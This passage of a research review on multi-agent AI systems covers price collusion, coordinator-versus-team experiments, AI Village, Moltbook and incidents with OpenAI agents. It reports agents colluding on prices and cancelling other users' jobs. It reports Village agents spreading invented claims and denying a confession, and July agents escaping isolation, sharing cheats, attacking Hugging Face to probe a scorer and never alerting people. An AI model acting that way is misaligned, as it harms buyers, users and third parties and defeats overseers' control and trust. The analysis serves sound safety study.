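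They also increased the number of sellers, and reported prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level for three, four and five. But these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers. If nothing else in the market changed, their demand formula gives these benchmarks:

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
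| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers therefore reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers still charged about 15 per cent more than the competitive price, although their prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. Having more sellers makes collusion harder, as in the example of the shops, but five may not be enough to end it.

Telling agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that warnings were often insufficient when collusion was profitable and nothing in the market enforced the rule. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions. Asking the model beforehand is no safeguard either, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller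 to collude.

### Who gains and who loses

Whether the sellers in these experiments coordinated well depends on whom one counts. Suppose that in Lin and colleagues' GPT-4.1 run each firm kept the product it could make for 40, and that output fell equally for both products. Their formulas then give these amounts for each product:

| | Competitive | Divided market | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | 1,344 | 976 | −27% |
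| Firms' profits | 1,444 | 1,797 | +24% |
| Total | 2,789 | 2,773 | −0.6% |

Everyone's combined gains hardly change, because the firm with the higher cost no longer makes the product, but the division is a success for the firms and a failure for the buyers. Lin and colleagues also saw firms divide the market when the costs were 49 and 50. Specialising saves almost nothing in that case, so buyers have even less to offset their loss.

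The studies chose different measures, so their results describe the welfare of different people.

| Study | What it measured | Whose welfare this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three languages | How the conflict ended | Nobody's directly |
| Anthropic, pricing | Whether sellers agreed on or matched prices | Nobody's directly |
| Calvano and colleagues | Mainly profits | Sellers |
| Fish and colleagues | Prices and profits | Sellers, and buyers through the price |
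| Lin and colleagues | Market shares and consumer surplus | Buyers |
| Keppo and colleagues | Prices | Buyers, through the price |
| Bichler and colleagues | Prices and shares of profit | Buyers and sellers |

For sellers, a price war is mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, and high prices are mutual cooperation. Training that helps agents escape such dilemmas, such as the methods that account for a partner's learning, could therefore also help them fix prices. A shopkeeper's agent should agree to a truce with a rival's agent when the two are wrecking the same program, but it should not agree on prices with that rival. Both agents gain from agreeing in either case, so their payoffs alone are not enough to judge the agreement. Its effects on customers, and on any users whose instructions the agents gave up, also have to be considered.

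## Experiments comparing one coordinator with a team of separate agents

An agent that acts for everyone has no rival to sabotage or undercut. Paliskara and colleagues tested how much this matters when users want different things but could easily compromise. They gave the same requests to a single coordinator and to teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could message one another in peer teams but not in silent teams.

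The 77 scenarios, including the overnight cluster described at the start, covered four kinds of shared resource. In the cluster scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 researchers shared a token budget. In a release queue, four people each wanted a software fix included before a deadline, but the test machines could not check every fix in time. At a clinic, urgent patients called when every appointment was taken, so an agent had to move a routine patient to fit each one in. In the remaining scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip for 4 to 16 people, one of whom had made a specific request.

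The first two scores below are the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the patient they displaced losing theirs altogether. The last score is how often the final order or booking met the specific request.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 peer team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 peer team |
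|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Personal assistants | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Silent teams did far worse on the budget, reaching 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. The study also used two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max, and the coordinator beat the peer team in most of the budget scenarios with every model. Sonnet 5's coordinator still achieved only a third of what the budget allowed.

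### Larger teams did less

On the cluster, the share of agents that took any action during the night fell as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 per cent in four-agent teams to 10 per cent in sixteen-agent teams, and with GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. An idle agent lets its user's jobs use up the budget, and the larger teams' lower scores were most closely associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

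Teams of GPT or Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average. Sonnet 5 teams did so 0.59 times a night, and Opus 5 teams never did. Nights with such interference usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario, so the group welfare measure can reward agents for overriding other users.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams with four and eight users overtook the coordinator.

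The comparison was uneven because the researchers told every lead to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done as well or better. The researchers also had to discard many runs because of errors at the model provider, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs with Sonnet 5 and the strongest kind of lead.

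### Ranking, information and separate objectives

A coordinator serves every user, knows every request and decides alone. The other three settings help to separate these advantages.

In the release queue, the main problem was the lack of an agreed ranking. Coordinators almost always completed the more valuable fix first. For any two fixes that a peer team completed, the more valuable one came first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues tried telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, with and without a team lead. These are average scores over the three release scenarios:

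| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92 | 93 |
| Peer team | 81 | 78 |
| Peer team told the order | 96 | 83 |
| Peer team told the order and to drop the last fix | 81 | 98 |
| Team lead, with the order and an instruction to drop the last fix | 97 | 97 |

A team could therefore do about as well without a lead once it knew the order, although Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told that the last fix was out. That extra instruction made Opus 5 teams worse. Each of the last three rows has only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead with no guidance lowered the score from 65 to 38 per cent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent with Sonnet 5. A lead seems to help by supplying a ranking and making the others act on it.

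The clinic experiment tested the effect of scattered information. One patient, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect, so he needs a blood test today. In the "assembled" version, he explains all this when he rings. In the "scattered" version, he asks only to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while ringing about her inhaler. All the agents had the same rule, which was to give urgent appointments to the patients with the greatest clinical need.

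| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: peer team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83 | 71 | 85 | 70 |
| Sonnet 5 | 89 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92 | 83 | 76 | 68 |

When the facts were assembled, three of the five peer teams scored within about four points of their coordinators, even though each caller still had a separate agent. Scattering the facts greatly widened the gap for those three models. It made little difference to the gap for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, so their teams must have had a problem other than scattered facts.

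Opus 5's agents mostly failed to act on facts they already had. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases they missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning, but the agents usually offered these patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With Sonnet 5, all the facts reached one agent in only 47 per cent of missed cases. Messages did not necessarily help. Opus 5's silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes, scored 81 per cent on runs where its peer teams scored 70 per cent.

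Stricter instructions fixed most of this. Before turning an urgent patient away, every agent had to look for a routine appointment to move. It also had to act on what relatives said and book the patient before ending the call. Success rose to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both rates were well above those of the corresponding coordinators, which again did not receive the new instructions.

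Agents that want the same thing can still choose badly as a group when the relevant facts are scattered among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. Single agents that had all the facts were right almost every time.

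For the personal assistants, information often arrived too late. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly, and an order that follows his note costs $91.90. Across all the scenarios and models, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of completed orders, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent. The software delivered a message only after the recipient had finished its current turn, so an agent could place the order before receiving the request.

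Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases but blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With this block, 73 per cent of the failed cases succeeded with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when they were rerun unchanged. Letting only a team lead place the order made no difference. The lead could still order before reading the request.

These results make it unlikely that having separate users was the main cause of the teams' poor scores. Every user kept an agent under each remedy, and some teams still overtook the coordinator. But an agent told to give way to more valuable work is no longer pursuing only its own user's wishes, so the remedies partly replaced separate objectives with a common one. The users were also fairly accommodating, so the results might not hold for users who refuse to give way, like those of the three agents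 that fought over one program.

### A common goal does not ensure coordination

If separate objectives were the main problem, teams with a common goal should match a single agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with avoiding harm. In ten of them, agents wrote proposals for a consulting client, based on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending and settled for $355 million.

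When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. A language model graded ethics against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but that difference explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

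The manager in each team split the work into narrow tasks, and agents doing cost projections or web searches rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. When agents did object, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one of the two software tasks, an agent proposed a news recommender that would maximise misinformation. The agent reviewing it had built a more balanced recommender itself but approved the proposal.

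With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in consulting and in a medical task but persisted in the news task. GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. They gave the two software tasks to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model. The manager divided the work, and the programmers could not message one another. In the medical task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

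No program could both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of $1,445. The budget covered treatment for at most 14, which would leave at least half the sepsis cases untreated. The news task had a similar conflict between getting page views and keeping misinformation out of 50 recommended articles. Agents therefore had to choose between safety and money. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below a single agent's.

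| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

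### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. Each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Programmer agents that had finished one part of the system often treated the safety of the whole as someone else's job. A language model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents.

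Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. In the news task, it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the sepsis result is an association and may overstate the behaviours' effect.

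The experiments included several changes to the team. One change made a single programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety document stating the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
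| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replacing the team with one agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the lead and document together was the most reliable remedy. It brought every model's sepsis score into the range of single agents, and brought every model except Opus 4.6 close to that range in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, since each still had seven others who might deal with a problem.

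These agents got their common goal only from their instructions, whereas the teams in Jha and colleagues' study learned to share information by training on a shared reward. Training agents together might reduce diffusion of responsibility, but neither study tested this.

### Tasks where several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models, in 260 combinations. One kind of team had a leader, one debated as equals, one combined the two, and in the fourth the agents worked alone and pooled their answers. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less than a single agent did. The table shows average success rates, with the best and worst kind of team for each set of tasks.

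| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The average effect of using a team, across all tasks and kinds of team, was close to zero. Financial analysis gained most because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see both, and used much of its budget on messages.

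Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain. This threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line tasks, but using a team helped greatly with financial analysis and hardly at all with command-line tasks. How easily the work can be divided seems to matter more. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed more often alone, which leaves less room for improvement, but they may also waste less effort on coordination.

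Searching also divides well among agents. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own computer and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The agents built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

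Much of that difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both was better than using either alone. The experiment compared communicating agents with independent ones, and had no single coordinator.

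Communication helped less when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups organised themselves, some had assigned roles, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work to the others. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. Groups of older models produced many conflicting changes that never went into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

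The chief executive may have failed where Paliskara and colleagues' team leads succeeded because the cluster had a clear shortage to manage and a ranking that a lead could work out. The game's problem was largely a matter of taste, and the chief executive was a copy of the same model as the other agents.

A single agent therefore works better when each decision depends on the others, as with a tight budget, a fixed sequence of steps or the safety of a whole system. Several agents are better suited to work that they can divide into separate parts and easily combine. When users need their own agents, a ranking that all the agents know and one agent responsible for the whole can achieve much of what a coordinator would.

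### Limits of the comparison

Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that current models could handle, so that failures would reflect poor coordination. For the clinic, they kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80 per cent of the time during development. However, this selection favours the coordinator and leaves out scenarios that would overwhelm a single agent.

The scores also leave out some of what users care about. In the personal-assistant scenarios, an order counts as a success if it honours one person's request, regardless of what the others get. In the sepsis task, teams with low safety scores usually also spent less, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard. That standard is reasonable when the alternative is untreated sepsis, but a single agent's judgement is not always right.

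Opus 5 peer teams use about 3.4 billion tokens to run the 74 budget, clinic and personal-assistant scenarios once, out of about 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

A coordinator may also be unavailable. To arrange the dinner, the coordinator read all four colleagues' private notes, including their medical conditions. Colleagues might accept sharing that information, but rival companies are unlikely to show one agent their plans and let it decide whose work goes first. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that many groups of agents will form without anyone designing them, so they may not have a team lead.

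## Observations of AI agents outside the laboratory

AI agents also form groups outside experiments. Observing these groups can show what happens when real money or real computers are at stake, when the agents come from different developers, and when they interact for weeks or years. But there is no control group to show what would have happened otherwise. The records are often incomplete, and it can be hard to tell whether a person or a program made a particular decision.

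### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published the best-known field counterpart to the laboratory pricing studies in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. They studied German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available by 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

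After stations adopted the software, their margins, the gap between price and wholesale cost, rose only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 working paper. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. However, researchers could not force a station to cut its price and watch the rival's response, so the study lacks the direct evidence of punishment that the laboratory experiments provided.

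The inference about adoption is also uncertain, because a new manager or company policy could change a station's pricing in similar ways. Stations might also have bought the software when they already expected higher margins. To address this, the study used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station adopted, since a decision at headquarters should have little to do with conditions on one street. That works only if the adopting brands made no other changes that raised margins. And if two rivals bought software from the same supplier, the software's design could have kept prices high without either program learning to cooperate.

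### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which language models from several developers work towards a common goal in public. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI abilities, started the project with four agents running two hours a day, and it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each has its own virtual computer, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. A goal usually lasts one to three weeks. Past goals include opening merchandise shops and reducing global poverty, and every few weeks the agents choose their own.

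After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. In condensing, agents tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. In the poverty project, the agents built a website to check whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the site was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

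Agents divided some of the work by adding whatever part occurred to them. When they could ask people to carry out physical tasks, Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Others praised the idea and enlarged it, while o3 drew a flowchart for handling the data. Within five minutes they had planned time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and an event spanning 24 time zones. The additions were individually reasonable but together made the project unworkable.

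The agents could also favour agreement over evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied doing so. Sonnet continued to deny it after another agent produced the timestamped record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading "unverified information". On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

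De Marzo and colleagues' agents followed a majority on a question with no right answer, while a group of Village agents could settle on a wrong answer even when the correct record was available. This resembles the laboratory groups that chose badly although their members had the relevant facts between them. But Kozobarich describes memorable cases without saying how common they were, and no single agent attempted the same goals for comparison. The Village's staff also influence the agents by setting goals, correcting mistakes and reminding idle agents to work.

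### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses a public dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days, or about six comments per post. Such activity could come from a functioning society or from agents that reply without engaging with what the others say.

Studies of the site disagree about how organised its agents were. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, summarises an analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that most agents never returned to discussions they had started. Agents reciprocated far less than people do on human platforms, and most comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered. Other studies found trade in digital tokens, movements resembling religions and manifestos for self-government. Simon suggests that these studies may describe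 different parts of the same population. A site could have a few organised communities even if most of its conversations did not develop.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents. Lewis examined three agents whose posts had machine signatures that, in Lewis's view, rule out a person posing as the agent, but three agents are too few to show how much of the rest was genuine. Even a post that a program wrote without help may reflect a person's wishes, because many of the agents read an editable file describing their character each time they start. An owner who writes "found a religion" in that file steers the agent's later posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the conversations became less hollow when the agents' instructions changed, so a count of posts alone is weak evidence of what agents do without human direction.

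### Unsanctioned groups of OpenAI agents

In 2026, two groups of OpenAI agents formed during testing or training without anyone intending it. OpenAI assigned their tasks, but their actions affected other people's systems.

The first group used a German programming wiki that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. According to Simon, agents working on web research tasks began editing it in May and made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the number of messages at 18,000. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. One agent could use several names, so the number of agents is unknown. Fortune (2026) later reported similar activity on other websites. The researchers who found it believed these agents were separate from the second group.

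In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

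Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the permitted way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat and came to believe, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

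The agents coordinated quite well in pursuit of this mistaken idea. Some searched for information, others built tools, and a few assigned work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents shared discoveries freely and developed rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. They didn't always follow these rules, and sometimes overwrote one another's work.

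New conventions also arose, as they had in the naming game. One agent created a personal mailbox, but no other agent wrote to it. Hours later, another agent apparently invented the same thing independently, and others used that mailbox and copied the idea. Agents could therefore develop the same habit without learning it from one another, even if it later spread by imitation.

Simon, who previously studied human communication in disasters, concludes that coordinating well, believing what is true and staying within one's authority are separate achievements. The July agents had some success only at coordinating. Simon suggests that they coordinated better than Moltbook's agents because they had a pressing common task. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in their models, instructions and tools. A common task is not enough by itself. In a benchmark Simon cites, groups of 50 or more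 agents exchanged many messages but never solved the hardest problems.

### A group goal, imitation or many copies with the same aim

Agents in the July group called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective". These names could mean that the group had a goal of its own, but the agents could also have been copying one another or pursuing the same aim individually.

The third explanation accounts for much of what happened. The agents had similar tasks and were mostly copies of one model, so they were likely to react to an impossible task in similar ways. A general method of deceiving the scorer would help them all, and an agent usually lost little by sharing what it knew. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each one's reasons for joining, with more than one label allowed.

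| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was one of the models involved in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Still, the figures suggest that most agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks.

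Imitation also had some effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another, and believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents work together.

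The strength of the effect is harder to judge. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent once one of them showed that it could work. The agents may have been copying one another, but each also had a new reason to think that taking part would be useful. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' conduct may therefore have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do.

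The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents risked or ended their own work to help the others. Several ran experiments that could make them fail their tasks, to send the others information they would never be able to use themselves. A purely individual aim does not explain this. But volunteers often believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects might already be "near zero". The agent that first proposed these experiments cancelled its own because it judged the risk to its score too great.

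By the definitions set out at the start, some of the agents had an agreed goal, at least for a time, since they accepted assignments and treated the scorer as a common problem. The evidence that they formed a group agent is weaker. A message board re-emerged after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one, but new copies facing the same kind of task could have rebuilt it without any lasting group persisting in its goal. The investigators also found that the agent that started the main board did not know about the earlier ones. Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend towards more ambitious goals, because agents with such goals have more reason to recruit help, but concedes that this group mostly kept to the modest aim of passing its tests.

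The remedy depends on the cause. If bad behaviour spreads mainly through messages, separating the agents or teaching them to distrust instructions from peers should help. Neither would stop copies of a model from reacting the same way to the same situation without communicating, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another family. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could run the same agents on the same impossible tasks but let only some of them see their peers' messages.

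Some agents left after recognising the activity as unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, much like the programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams who left safety to others. Others saw no easy way to report what they had found, so diffusion of responsibility is only part of the explanation.

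### What these cases leave untested

None of these cases tests whether a coordinator would have served people better than separate agents. The petrol stations had opposing interests, but their software's reasoning was hidden. OpenAI's agents left detailed records of their reasoning, but their aims mostly coincided and they did not have to reconcile the wishes of separate users. The Village mixes models from different developers, but usually gives them one goal. A closer test of the laboratory results would need records from agents that act for different people and share a budget, calendar or code repository.

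The OpenAI incidents also provide little evidence of how often agents in ordinary use form such groups. The July agents ran with reduced safeguards on unusually difficult tasks, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The behaviour is not confined to one company, however. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

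## Comparison with human institutions

Institutions are lasting sets of rules with ways to monitor and enforce them, and they have long let people with different aims depend on one another. A merchant can pay a stranger in another country, and farmers can share a canal with neighbours they dislike, because the rules make other people's behaviour predictable enough to rely on. Evans and colleagues, who argue for aligning AI through institutions, assume that rules could make AI agents similarly predictable, and researchers have begun to test this.

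### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the problem an economy has to solve is how to use knowledge that is scattered among many people, none of whom has all of it. If one planner knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, deciding how to use those resources would be a matter of calculation.

Prices let people adjust to events they don't know about. Hayek's example, quoted in Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, is a shortage of tin. Whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, without needing to know what happened or who needs it more.

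The agents on the overnight cluster had a similar problem, since each began with only its own user's message. If the price of tokens had risen until the jobs fitted the budget, and each researcher had the same credit to spend over the week, Rosa's agent could have postponed her large job until Friday because tokens were expensive that night. It would not have needed to know about Nadia's meeting.

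But a price reflects what people are willing to pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their needs. It can also be misleading if sellers control it, as with the pricing agents described earlier, which kept prices high when nothing was scarce.

### Sharing a canal in Valencia

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources, such as fisheries and canals, without government control or division into private property. Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that people would ruin a shared resource without one of these measures. One of the oldest cases in Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* is the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain, where 84 farmers met in 1435 to approve written rules for two canals.

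Each farmer gains by taking extra water, and the farmers further along the canal bear the loss. The rules therefore require farmers to take water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he may take what his crops need but may not waste any. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first. The farmers elect the official who runs their canal, and a court of these officials meets every Thursday outside the cathedral to settle disputes and fine offenders.

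Taking turns also makes cheating easy to spot. The next farmer in line is waiting for the water, so he has his own reason to watch the farmer before him, even if he doesn't care about anyone else's crops.

### Ostrom's principles and how well they held

Ostrom found no single set of rules that all the lasting communities shared, but she identified eight general principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked them against 91 later studies. It also coded 77 cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it met. It split three of the principles in two. The totals in the table vary because many studies did not mention every principle.

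| Principle | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
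| 4a. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

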